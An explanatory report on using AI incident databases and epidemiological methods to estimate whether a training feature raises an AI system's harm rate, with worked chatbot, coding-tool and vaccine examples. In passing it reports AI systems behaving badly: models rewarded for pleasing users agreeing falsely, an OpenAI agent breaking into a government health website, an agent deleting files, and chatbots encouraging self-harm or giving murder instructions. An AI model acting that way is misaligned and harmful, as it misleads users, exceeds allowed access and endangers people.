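# Estimating from incident reports whether a training feature raises an AI system's harm rate

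## What incident reports record and what a study must add

An AI incident report is a press or official account of an event in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed someone. For example, a report might describe a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, a driverless car hitting a cyclist, or a software agent deleting a customer's files. Several organisations collect these reports, and researchers, regulators and insurers search the collections for patterns. They often want to find causes of harm, because developers build AI systems in different ways and some may be more dangerous than others.

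A training feature is a property of a model's training that some systems have and others lack. For instance, some developers train a chatbot partly on users' ratings of its answers. A model rewarded for pleasing users might learn to agree with them when it should not. A deployment feature, such as memory that carries over between conversations, belongs to the product around the model. For either kind, the question is whether use of systems with the feature produces more harm per unit of use than comparable use of systems without it.

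The harm rate is the number of harms divided by the amount of use, which may be measured in miles driven, conversations or users. The rate ratio is the harm rate with the feature divided by the harm rate without it. If similar people do similar things with the systems that have the feature and those that don't, a rate ratio of 2 means that the feature doubles the harm rate, and a rate ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. Incident reports record only some of the harms, and they don't record the amount of use.

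### Where the reports come from

Most public collections of incidents start from news reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from the public and attaches each article or court document to an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Ten articles about one crash are therefore ten reports of one incident, which a study should count once. Other collections define incidents differently. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs its own incident monitor, requires that harm has happened, while the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, also includes events that could have caused harm.

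The law requires some incident reports. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Little of what is reported is likely to reach outside researchers. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that nobody has a mandate to publish the European reports, and that the California law and its New York counterpart cover only a handful of developers and the most serious incidents.

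Users also complain to the company, the police or a journalist, and they notice problems that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Lawsuits leave a public record, but the number filed depends on the legal market as well as on harm, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents that includes an index of incidents. The same paper notes that people report more incidents to the AIID when AI gets more public attention, so reports rise along with use even if nothing has become more dangerous.

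Each of these routes favours some harms over others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of who takes responsibility after AI harms, concludes that incident data of this sort typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often harms occur. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, finds large, English-speaking firms overrepresented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that sudden, legally visible events get recorded, while slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce anything to report. If rewarding a system for pleasing users causes harm slowly, a study of reported deaths and injuries could correctly find no effect on those outcomes and still miss the harm.

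Reports also rarely identify the feature. Public databases lack the activity logs and system details investigators would need, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A product can also keep its name when its model changes. Researchers therefore have to find out from other sources which systems had the feature, and on what dates.

### What a ratio of report counts contains

In this invented example, people hold 900 million conversations in one year with chatbots that have the feature and 300 million with chatbots that lack it. After investigators merge duplicate reports, the public record contains 45 harms from conversations with the feature and 10 from conversations without it.

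| | With the feature | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported harms | 45 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Conversations | 900 million | 300 million | 3 |
| Reported harms per 100 million conversations | 5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

A harm gets into the record only if somebody uses a system, the use does harm, and somebody reports it. Many steps lie between a harm and a database entry, but their joint effect is a single number, the reporting probability: the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in the data set. The expected number of reports is then the amount of use, times the harm rate, times the reporting probability. Write this product once for systems with the feature and once for systems without it, divide, and the result is

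$$\frac{\text{reports with}}{\text{reports without}} = \text{rate ratio} \times \text{ratio of amounts of use} \times \text{reporting ratio}$$

where the reporting ratio is the reporting probability with the feature divided by the reporting probability without it. Mengesha and colleagues put the same idea in words: raw counts from any source mix up how readily people report, how widely a system is in use, and how often use does harm.

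In the example, the ratio of reported harms is 4.5 and the ratio of amounts of use is 3, so the rate ratio times the reporting ratio must equal 1.5. We can't tell from the data how much of the 1.5 comes from each. If harms are reported equally often in both groups, the feature raises the harm rate by 50%. But if 3% of harms with the feature are reported and only 2% of harms without it, perhaps because journalists know the products with the feature better, the true numbers of harms are 1,500 and 500. That is one per 600,000 conversations in both groups, so the feature has no effect on the harm rate. If the percentages are instead 3% and 1%, the true numbers are 1,500 and 1,000, the rate ratio is 0.5, and the feature halves the harm rate.

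A fairly small difference in reporting rates between systems with and without the training feature is enough to distort the estimated rate ratio. Low reporting alone does not distort it. If one harm in a thousand is reported in both groups, the study still gives the right ratio on average.

Drug-safety researchers have faced this problem for decades, since doctors report only some of the side effects they see. They call such voluntary reporting *spontaneous reporting*. *Comparing the toxicity of two drugs in the framework of spontaneous reporting* warns that unequal reporting can exaggerate, cancel or reverse a comparison between two drugs, and proposes a way to calculate the range of reporting ratios within which a conclusion holds. In *Is reporting rate a good predictor of risks associated with drugs?*, Pierfitte, Bégaud and colleagues (1999) describe the usual working assumption that under-reporting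 should be about the same for similar drugs with the same use, in the same country, over the same period on the market. The nearest equivalent for AI would be two similarly well-known chatbots, launched at the same time and sold to the same public.

The estimate is also subject to chance. With 45 and 10 reports, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is √(1/45 + 1/10), or about 0.35. Even if reporting is equal, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio is 0.76 to 2.98, so the example is compatible with no effect. Ten times as many reports in each group (450 and 100) would narrow the interval to between 1.21 and 1.86. The data would then show that the feature raises the harm rate at reporting ratios below 1.21 and lowers it at reporting ratios above 1.86.

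The choice of unit can also change the estimate. Suppose each user of the systems with the feature holds 30 conversations a year and each user of the others holds 20. The systems with the feature then have 30 million users and the others have 15 million, so the ratio of reported harms per user is 2.25, compared with 1.5 per conversation. Both ratios are correct, but the rate per conversation omits any harm the feature causes by leading people to hold more conversations. Investigators need to decide beforehand which effect they want to measure.

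The literature uses "exposure" in several senses. In epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed across populations, it means the factor under investigation, such as smoking, a drug, or here the training feature. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), which applies an epidemiological design to AI agents, uses the word in that sense. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, which is the amount of use. Atherton and McGregor mean something similar when they advise against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a "defensible exposure denominator". In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), exposure is people's contact with AI, as in exposure to polluted air. To avoid confusion, this report uses "feature" and "amount of use" instead.

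### Cohort and case-control studies

A cohort study follows use with and without the feature and counts the harms in each group. With the numbers above, it needs all 1.2 billion conversations in the denominator, sorted by feature, and it gives rates of 5 and 3.3 harms per 100 million conversations. The design has a large advantage if the investigators can also look for the harms themselves. They could run the same detection software over every conversation in both groups, or question every user in the same way, which would bring the reporting ratio close to 1. If they take the harms from newspapers, the reporting ratio remains unknown, even though the denominator is sound.

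Outsiders can seldom count 1.2 billion conversations, let alone sort them by whether they had the feature. A case-control study avoids the count by comparing the harms, called cases, with a sample of the use that produced them, called controls. Of the 55 cases, 45 had the feature and 10 did not, so the odds of the feature among cases are 45 to 10, or 4.5. The investigators then draw 400 conversations at random from the year. On average, 300 will have the feature and 100 will not, so the odds among controls are 3. The odds ratio is 4.5 divided by 3, or 1.5, the same as the ratio from the full count.

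The agreement follows from rearranging a fraction:

$$\frac{45/900}{10/300} = \frac{45/10}{900/300} \approx \frac{45/10}{300/100} = 1.5$$

The ratio of the two harm rates equals the ratio of the case counts divided by the ratio of the amounts of use. A random sample of conversations can estimate the ratio of use even when the totals are unknown. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2012), in *Case–control studies*, illustrate this with a town of 120,000 young women, 40,000 of whom take the contraceptive pill. In one year, 8 pill users and 4 non-users have a first heart attack, so the rate ratio in the full population is 4. Comparing the 12 cases with 600 randomly chosen women, 200 on the pill and 400 not, gives an odds ratio of (8/4) ÷ (200/400), which is also 4.

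Sampling reduces precision only slightly. In the chatbot example, the confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 2.98 with a complete count of the 1.2 billion conversations, and from 0.73 to 3.09 with a sample of 400. About three quarters of the uncertainty, measured as variance, comes from the ten cases without the feature.

Miettinen (1976), in *Estimability and Estimation in Case-Referent Studies*, showed that the odds ratio from an ordinary case-control study estimates the rate ratio even when the disease is common, provided the study collects new cases as they arise and samples the population they arise from. Older textbooks taught that the disease must be rare, but that condition matters only when investigators wait until the end and take their controls from those who were not harmed. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, compares the sampling methods using two groups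 of 20,000 people, of whom 6,000 and 3,000 fall ill over ten years. Controls from those still healthy at the end give an odds ratio of 2.43. Controls from everyone at the start give 2.00, the ratio of the two risks, and controls from the time people spent at risk give 2.18, the rate ratio. The three are practically identical when harm occurs in one conversation in millions, but they would differ for something common, such as whether a user ever receives a flattering falsehood.

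Timing is a more practical worry, because AI products change their market share within months. Suppose the feature spreads during the year. People hold 300 million conversations with it and 200 million without it in the first half, then 600 million and 100 million in the second. The totals are still 900 million and 300 million. Investigators who start late and draw all their controls from the second half will find odds of 6 among the controls and an odds ratio of 0.75. A feature with an apparent rate ratio of 1.5 will look protective, only because its share of use was higher in the months they sampled. Drawing controls in proportion to use over the whole year restores the 1.5.

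Investigators can also draw one or more controls at the time each case occurs, and Vandenbroucke and Pearce regard this matching on time as the most exact solution. The analysis has to preserve the matching. Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*, give an example in which people keep moving into the group with the factor under study while the true rate ratio stays at 2.5. Comparing each case with its own controls gives 2.50, while pooling everyone in one table gives 2.31. If the rate ratio changes over time, as it might when a developer updates a model every few weeks, even the matched odds ratio can differ from the overall rate ratio. In their example with a ratio that climbs from 1.25 to 5 over three weeks, the overall rate ratio is 3.34 and the matched odds ratio is 3.02. These errors are small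 compared with the error that an unknown reporting ratio can cause.

A study can sample moments in time instead of people. Vandenbroucke and Pearce explain that, to learn whether telephoning causes car accidents, researchers can compare the moment of each accident with other moments when the same driver was driving, and check the phone records for both. Someone who switches between two chatbots could serve as their own control in the same way.

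A case-control study alone does not give the harm rates. From the 400 conversations, we can estimate that three quarters of use has the feature, but not how many conversations there are in total. Miettinen shows how to calculate the separate rates if that total is known from another source. The design also does not remove the effect of the reporting ratio. If the 45 cases with the feature and the 10 without come from the news, the odds ratio of 1.5 is still the rate ratio multiplied by the reporting ratio.

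### Choosing the controls

Investigators use the controls to estimate how much use occurs with and without the feature, so they must choose them without regard to the feature. If they instead pick 200 conversations with the feature and 200 without, the odds among controls are 1. The odds ratio is then 4.5, the raw ratio of report counts, with no correction for use.

That mistake can also happen by accident, through selection bias, which arises when the chance that a case or a control enters the study depends on the feature. Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*, give the example of recruiting controls by telephone, which tends to leave out poor people without phones. In a chatbot study, the controls might be conversations donated by volunteers. If users of systems with the feature are half as likely to donate, a sample of 400 will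 contain 240 conversations with the feature and 160 without. The odds of the feature among the controls are then 1.5, and the odds ratio is 3, double what it should be.

An unequal reporting probability is the same fault on the side of the cases, and one formula covers both:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \text{rate ratio} \times \frac{\text{reporting ratio}}{\text{control sampling ratio}}$$

The control sampling ratio is the chance that a conversation with the feature becomes a control, divided by the same chance for a conversation without the feature. It was one half in the volunteer example and one third in the balanced sample.

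The basic rule in Wacholder and colleagues is that cases and controls should come from the same source population, meaning all the use from which the reported harms arose. A good control is a conversation that would have become a case in the same data set if it had gone wrong. When the cases come from English-language news, conversations in Korean are mostly poor controls, since a harm in one of them would probably never have been reported there. Wacholder and colleagues give the example of male infertility. An infertile man becomes a case only if he is trying to have children and sees a doctor about it, so the controls should be men who would have done the same. Exclusions have to apply to both groups, so investigators break the rule if they drop minors from the controls for privacy but keep them among the cases.

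Wacholder and colleagues also require that errors in measuring the feature be equally common among cases and controls. AI studies could easily fail this requirement. After a death, lawyers and reporters may establish exactly which model version the person was using, but for an ordinary conversation, investigators may have only the user's memory to rely on.

### Comparing reports with other reports

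Often the researcher has only the incident database and no sample of ordinary use. A case-only comparison compares harms with other harms. Its crudest form is the percentage of reports that involve the feature, here 45 of 55, or 82%. This is much weaker evidence against the feature than it would be if fewer conversations involved it, because 75% of all conversations do.

A better form uses other kinds of harm for comparison. Suppose the 55 reports concern self-harm, and the same database holds 165 reports of chatbots leaking private data, 135 with the feature and 30 without. The odds that a report involves a system with the feature are 4.5 in both sets, so the odds ratio is 1. This could happen because the feature is harmless and journalists cover systems with it 1.5 times as thoroughly, whatever the harm. In that case the reporting ratio cancels, which is the method's great attraction. But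 the counts would be the same if reporting were equal and the feature raised both kinds of harm by half.

The comparison is therefore informative only if the feature does not affect the yardstick harm and the reporting ratio is the same for both kinds of harm. Wacholder and colleagues set similar conditions for studies that use hospital patients with other diseases as controls. Drug-safety researchers routinely run such comparisons to find pairs of drug and side effect that deserve a proper study, but they do not accept the result as a measure of risk. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that voluntary reports contain nothing about people who took the drug and stayed well. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* says that such figures had moderate to weak correlations with relative risks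 from proper studies, and only for certain types of reaction. The method is particularly ill-suited to a training feature that changes a model's general behavior, because it is hard to name a harm that such a feature would certainly not affect.

### Confounding

Even if reporting is equal and the sampling faultless, so that the rate ratio really is 1.5, the feature may not be the cause. The excess could come from a confounder, something that affects harm and also differs between systems with and without the feature. Suppose every harm in the example arises in conversations about personal distress. These make up 450 million of the 900 million conversations with the feature and 100 million of the 300 million without it, because the systems with the feature happen to be popular as companions. With 45 harms in the 450 million and 10 in the 100 million, the rate in conversations about distress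 is one per 10 million in both groups, so the whole excess comes from the difference in what people talk about.

Comparing conversations about distress only with each other removes this confounder, and requires only a record of the topic for cases and controls. But if the feature itself leads people to confide in the system, the extra conversations about distress are part of its effect, and adjusting for topic will hide harm that the study is meant to measure. Determining which came first requires information about the product and its users that is not in the table.

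Unrecorded confounders are harder to deal with. Wacholder and colleagues recommend choosing controls among whom the unmeasured factor varies little. For example, a study of environmental risks can use siblings as controls because they share much of their genetic inheritance. The closest equivalent in AI would be two versions of one product that differ only in the feature and have the same users. But developers seldom change one thing at a time, and where a feature varies only between models, it varies along with everything else that distinguishes them.

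## Counting reports by chatbot in the AI Incident Database

The simplest way to compare AI systems is to count the incidents that involve each one. Researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, did this with the AIID's incidents for 2025. According to Voice&Data (2026), they found 346 incidents, of which 35 named ChatGPT and 11 each named Grok, Claude and Gemini. Most of the incidents named no AI system. These counts alone don't show that ChatGPT is about three times as dangerous as its rivals.

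Comparing whole products can't isolate the effect of a training feature, but anyone who studies a feature with incident reports has to start from counts like these. They would sort the chatbots by whether they have the feature and add up the incidents in each group, so any error in the counts would carry into the group totals.

### What the 35 incidents are

The 35 incidents range from copyright disputes in German courts to mental health problems after long use. Rewarding a model for high user ratings might contribute to the mental health problems, but probably not to the copyright disputes. Researchers studying that feature should therefore decide which kind of harm to count before they start.

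Anyone trying to reproduce the 35 also has to decide which incidents involve ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page lists incidents by role, including victim. In February 2025, for example, fraudsters imitated ChatGPT's subscription service to steal passwords, and a search for every mention of ChatGPT would include that case. The editors also use separate tags for "OpenAI large language models" and "Chatbots", so the total depends on which tags the researcher combines.

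Some incidents name several chatbots. On the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page, an incident about Russian propaganda names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and others because an audit had tested ten chatbots. Such an incident adds one to each chatbot's count, which moves the ratio between the counts closer to 1. If five of the 2025 incidents named both ChatGPT and Claude, removing them would leave ChatGPT with 30 incidents and Claude with 6, a ratio of 5 instead of 3.2.

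Counting by product name can also hide the feature. In a 2024 incident, users got ChatGPT to play a sexually explicit boyfriend. The older GPT-3.5 model regularly complied, while GPT-4 resisted more. Both count as ChatGPT, so a count by product would not show a feature that only one of them had.

The count for 2025 is also not final. RockCyber, a security site, cites 362 incidents for the year from the 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report, compared with Cybernews's 346. Editors keep adding old events as new facts emerge. A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 became Incident 1487 after victims' families and lawyers alleged in 2026 that the accused had discussed mass shootings with ChatGPT. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists that number in its batch for May through July 2026. Comparing a recent year with an earlier one will therefore undercount the recent year's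 incidents, especially those whose connection to AI tends to emerge in court.

### How much use would explain 35 against 11

The ratio of the counts is 35/11, or about 3.2. As the previous section showed, this equals the rate ratio times the usage ratio times the reporting ratio. If we assume for now that the counts are right and that harms from both chatbots are equally likely to be reported, the rate ratio depends only on how much more people use ChatGPT.

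| ChatGPT's use, as a multiple of the other chatbot's | Rate ratio, ChatGPT to the other | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 3.1 |
| 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.32 to 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.63 |

ChatGPT and a rival chatbot have equal rates of reported incidents if ChatGPT has 3.2 times the rival's use. Because the counts are small, the data show a higher harm rate for ChatGPT only if it has less than 1.6 times the rival's use, and a lower rate only if it has more than 6.3 times. Between those two figures, the data are compatible with equal harm rates. The three rivals have equal counts, so the least used of them has the highest rate of reported incidents.

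The usage ratio is hard to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* builds its index of AI use partly from public user numbers, but these are weekly users for ChatGPT and monthly users for Gemini. If 100 million people each open a chatbot once a month, it has 100 million monthly users but only about 25 million weekly ones. The index also includes daily messages for ChatGPT but not for its rivals. And Gemini is built into Google search, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so how much it is used depends on whether an AI answer above the search results counts as a conversation. The table requires usage figures for two chatbots in the same unit, and none of these series provides them.

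### Incidents that name no system

If no incident names more than one of the four chatbots, 68 of the 346 incidents name one of them and 278 name none. Based on the count alone, any of those 278 could involve ChatGPT. The economist Charles Manski developed a method for handling such gaps, called worst-case bounds, which fills in the missing information in the most extreme ways possible and reports the range. ChatGPT's share of chatbot incidents is 35/346, or 10%, if all 278 involve other chatbots, and 313/346, or 90%, if all 278 involve ChatGPT.

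This range is wider than it needs to be, because many of the incidents involve no chatbot. Cybernews classed 179 of the 346 as deepfakes, meaning faked voices, videos or images of real people. The incident tracker run by MIT similarly attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images. If we set the deepfakes aside, 167 incidents remain, of which 99 name none of the four chatbots. Let *a* be the number of those 99 that involve ChatGPT and *b* the number that involve another chatbot. The rest involve no chatbot at all. Then

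$$\text{ChatGPT's share} = \frac{35 + a}{68 + a + b}, \qquad a + b \le 99$$

The share ranges from 35/167 (21%) when *b* is 99 to 134/167 (80%) when *a* is 99. If none of the 99 involves a chatbot, the share is 35/68 (51%).

The same reasoning bounds the comparison with a single rival. ChatGPT has between 35 and 134 incidents and Claude between 11 and 110, so the ratio of ChatGPT's count to Claude's lies between 0.32 and 12. If ChatGPT had five times Claude's use, the ratio of their incident rates could be anywhere from 0.06 to 2.4, even before we allow for unequal reporting or chance.

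These bounds assume that the 68 named incidents are separate events, that none of them is a deepfake, and that nobody made the deepfakes with a chatbot. Any of these assumptions might be wrong. Several chatbots can generate images, for instance, and each deepfake made with one would widen the range. Some of the 99 also name a different product, and each of those lowers the upper bound. One concerns Nomi, a companion chatbot that gave detailed instructions for murder when an IT professional tested it.

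Ignoring the unnamed incidents amounts to assuming that they divide among the chatbots as the named ones do. This assumption is wrong if journalists name some products more readily than others. If they name ChatGPT in 80% of the incidents that involve it and Claude in only 50%, the true counts are about 44 for ChatGPT and 22 for Claude, and the ratio is 2 instead of 3.2.

A better approach is to read the 99 incidents and search court papers and company statements for the system involved. If researchers establish that 60 involve no chatbot and can't resolve the other 39, the bounds on ChatGPT's share narrow to between 33% and 69%, and the ratio of its share to Claude's is between 0.7 and 6.7. Reading will not settle every case, because even the developer is unknown in almost half of the AIID's incidents, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*.

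### The stages between a harm and a database entry

Worst-case bounds don't account for harms that never reach the database. The reporting probability covers the whole path from harm to database, but it helps to divide that path into six stages. The percentages below are invented, and each is the chance that a harm passes a stage, given that it passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | What has to happen | Well-known chatbot | Lesser-known chatbot |
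|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 60% | 50% |
| Attribution | Somebody connects it with the AI system | 48% | 40% |
| Recording | Somebody writes it down | 60% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record becomes public | 12% | 10% |
| Capture | The database's editors or software find it | 60% | 50% |
| Scope | It meets the database's definition | 96% | 80% |
| All six | | 1.2% | 0.4% |

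At every stage, harms from the well-known chatbot are 1.2 times as likely to get through. Over six stages, these small differences compound to a factor of almost 3 (1.2⁶). If people used the two chatbots equally and each caused 3,000 harms, their harm rates would be the same, but the database would contain 36 incidents for the well-known chatbot and 12 for the other. These numbers are close to the actual counts of 35 and 11.

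Whether harm is detected depends on the victim as well as the system. According to the AI Incident Database, an Australian patient, Rebecca Green, found that an AI note-taker had added a false claim of drug use to her medical record. A patient who never reads the record would not find out. A training feature could also affect detection directly. People may be slower to notice a mistake when the chatbot agrees with them. If so, some of the harm caused by rewarding a chatbot for pleasing users would go unnoticed.

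Linking an incident to a chatbot can take years. In October 2024, a student stabbed three young boys in Zürich. The AIID's report of his use of ChatGPT to plan the attack dates from September 2026, when the case went to trial and the indictment described it. If the police had not examined how he prepared, the attack would not have been connected to AI. Investigators are probably more likely to look for a chatbot they have heard of.

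Even when someone has recorded a harm, the record may stay inside a company, a hospital or a police force. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 incidents to company filings and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them themselves. A company that is more open than its competitors will look worse in the database. At least two of the AIID's 2025 incidents for Claude come from Anthropic's own accounts of misuse, including one about a Chinese state-linked group that used Claude Code for espionage. In the invented table, if the lesser-known chatbot's maker disclosed 30% of recorded harms instead of 10%, that alone would cancel the differences at all six stages.

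Human editors decide what enters the AIID, while the other main database, the OECD's monitor, selects events automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. Language models then classify the events that mention AI as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. On average, around 10 of the roughly 1,000 AI events a day are classified as incidents or hazards according to one figure on the page, and 30 according to another.

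Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could be counted as one incident or as one for every family. They note that a popular chatbot can fail many people in nearly the same way, and suggest recording such repeats as variants of a known incident. One entry can therefore represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 12 entries from 2025 about chatbots and self-harm represented at least 10,000 conversations. Merging repeats probably lowers the count most for the chatbot with the most users, which works against the increase that its fame causes at the other stages.

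The OECD's definitions make an even larger difference. *AIM*, the public page of the OECD's monitor, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, including a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center components. *Whose Risks Count?* used the monitor's entries from two months earlier, removed those without actual harm and merged duplicates, including events already in the AIID or the AIAAIC Repository, which left 6,129. Researchers who count the monitor's entries by company without this filtering would count lobbying and forecasts as actual harm.

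### How media attention affects the counts

The editors of both databases acknowledge how much the news shapes their counts. In a roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) explains that deepfake scams are prominent in reporting and "therefore reflected in our ingestion trends". The OECD calls its system a "media discourse monitor".

In a January 2026 conference presentation, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. On the monitor's page, the OECD now describes the share as having fallen. We would expect a stable share if more incidents got reported simply because journalists wrote more about AI, or if wider use of AI produced more news and more harm together. These figures can't distinguish the two explanations, so dividing incidents by news stories does not replace dividing them by use.

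The kinds of harm that journalists cover also change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes' share of the coverage grew, some shrank, and others rose and fell. These shifts can distort comparisons between chatbots, because their users do different things. If one chatbot mostly harms children and another mostly leaks private data, a shift in journalists' interest from privacy to child safety will make the first look more dangerous, even if neither has changed.

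The monitor may count a harm several times if it stays in the news for months, while a harm that gets one article can count only once. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A later step merges similar entries, but it can miss some. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website in June 2026. The monitor has an incident dated November 10 about the same break-in, because the prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response.

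Public attention to AI incidents can also fade as AI becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while companies' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar therefore fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. The paper also reports a fall in a broader index, which combines several measures of incidents and use, and interprets that fall as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable. But it says that growing underreporting in the AIID probably far outweighs the effect of public attention.

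Figures for OpenAI alone are consistent with that suspicion. From 2024 to 2025, its content moderation actions and related reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell only to 87.5% of their earlier level. This is weak evidence, since the figures cover a shorter period, include harms that OpenAI prevented, and rise when the company invests in detection. Still, if journalists write about the first case of a new kind of failure but not the hundredth, the probability that an incident is reported will be lowest for the chatbot with the most users. We therefore can't assume that ChatGPT's fame has inflated its count of 35 incidents relative to the other chatbots' 11.

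### Coding tools that sign their work

Whether anyone can attribute a harm to an AI tool sometimes depends on the tool itself. Programmers increasingly use AI to write code, some of which contains security flaws. The Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public dashboard of flaws that AI coding tools introduced. It lists 78 flaws and 8 tools in its latest counts, which cover May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, and rates 43 of the flaws as critical or high in severity.

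Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, explained the method in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). The team starts from public security advisories, finds the code change that fixed each flaw, and traces back to the change that introduced it. If that earlier change carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, the team flags it. AI agents then examine the software project's history to determine whether the AI-written code contributed to the flaw. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories scanned came with a fix, so the team can't trace most of the flaws.

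When the Radar had 74 confirmed flaws, Claude Code accounted for 49 and GitHub Copilot for 15, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *AI Coding Tools Are Flooding Open Source With Security Holes* (2026). Zhao says Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's inline suggestions, which programmers accept as they type, leave no trace. The count therefore misses more of the other tools' flaws and over-represents Claude Code, even if all 49 of its cases are genuine.

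The effect of this depends on how often Copilot's code can be recognised. If Claude Code signs everything and 31% of Copilot's flaws carry a signature, each tool has 49 flaws. If only 10% do, Copilot has 150, three times as many as Claude Code. Programmers can also remove signatures. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project, relies heavily on AI-written code and has over 300 security advisories. Zhao's team could confirm only about 20 of them as AI-related, because the programmers had removed most of the traces.

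Claude Code accounts for 66% of the 74 confirmed flaws. Zhao estimates that the true total across open-source software is 400 to 700. If it is 700, the Radar missed 626 flaws that could have come from any tool, so Claude Code's share of the total could be anywhere from 7% to 96%.

Researchers can remove much of this bias by applying the same test to ordinary code. According to Zhao, Claude Code made over 4% of public code changes on GitHub in February 2026, so its code would contain many flaws even if it were as safe as anyone's. For example, programmers might make 490,000 changes with Claude Code, all signed, and 1.5 million with Copilot, a tenth of them signed. If one change in 10,000 introduced a flaw with either tool, the Radar would find 49 flaws for Claude Code and 15 for Copilot. A random sample of signed changes from the same projects would contain the two tools in the same ratio,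 490,000 to 150,000. The odds ratio would be 1, the correct answer, because the missing signatures reduce Copilot's cases and controls by the same proportion.

This works only if flawed changes are as likely to keep their signature as sound ones. It also doesn't measure the safety of Copilot's inline suggestions, which never carry a signature and may be safer or more dangerous than its signed changes.

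## How a vaccine warning from voluntary reports was tested

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in infants. In August 1998 the US licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, and within a year doctors had reported several vaccinated infants with a dangerous bowel obstruction. As with AI incidents, nobody knew what share of cases had been reported. Researchers determined whether the vaccine raised the risk by searching medical records for infants with the obstruction and checking which had been vaccinated.

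This obstruction, called intussusception, occurs when one segment of the bowel folds into another. In the trials before licensing, it affected 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others. That difference could easily arise by chance, but the vaccine's label mentioned intussusception and included a request for doctors to report any cases.

### What the first reports could show

Reports go to VAERS, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the Food and Drug Administration. Manufacturers must report the side effects they hear of, while doctors and parents report voluntarily. By June 2, 1999, VAERS had received 10 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004). It had received four after all other vaccines combined in the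 previous eight years. Doctors may have been much more likely to report intussusception after RotaShield than after other vaccines, because its label listed the illness as something to look out for.

By July 7 the number of reports had reached 15. In CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), officials estimated how many cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose. Before the vaccine existed, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants with intussusception a year for every 100,000 infants. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, and the weeks following those doses add up to about 29,000 years, so about 15 cases would be expected by chance. VAERS held 11 cases that began within a week of a dose given before June.

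If doctors had reported every case, RotaShield would have looked harmless. The count was evidence of harm only if they had reported fewer than about 73% of cases (11/15), and CDC did not know what percentage they had reported.

The timing of the illness was better evidence. Of the 15 infants, 12 fell ill within a week of a dose, all between the third and seventh days. Parents and doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when illness follows soon after it, which could explain a cluster in the first week but not the absence of cases on the first two days. If each of the 12 cases had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of none falling on the first two would be about 2%.

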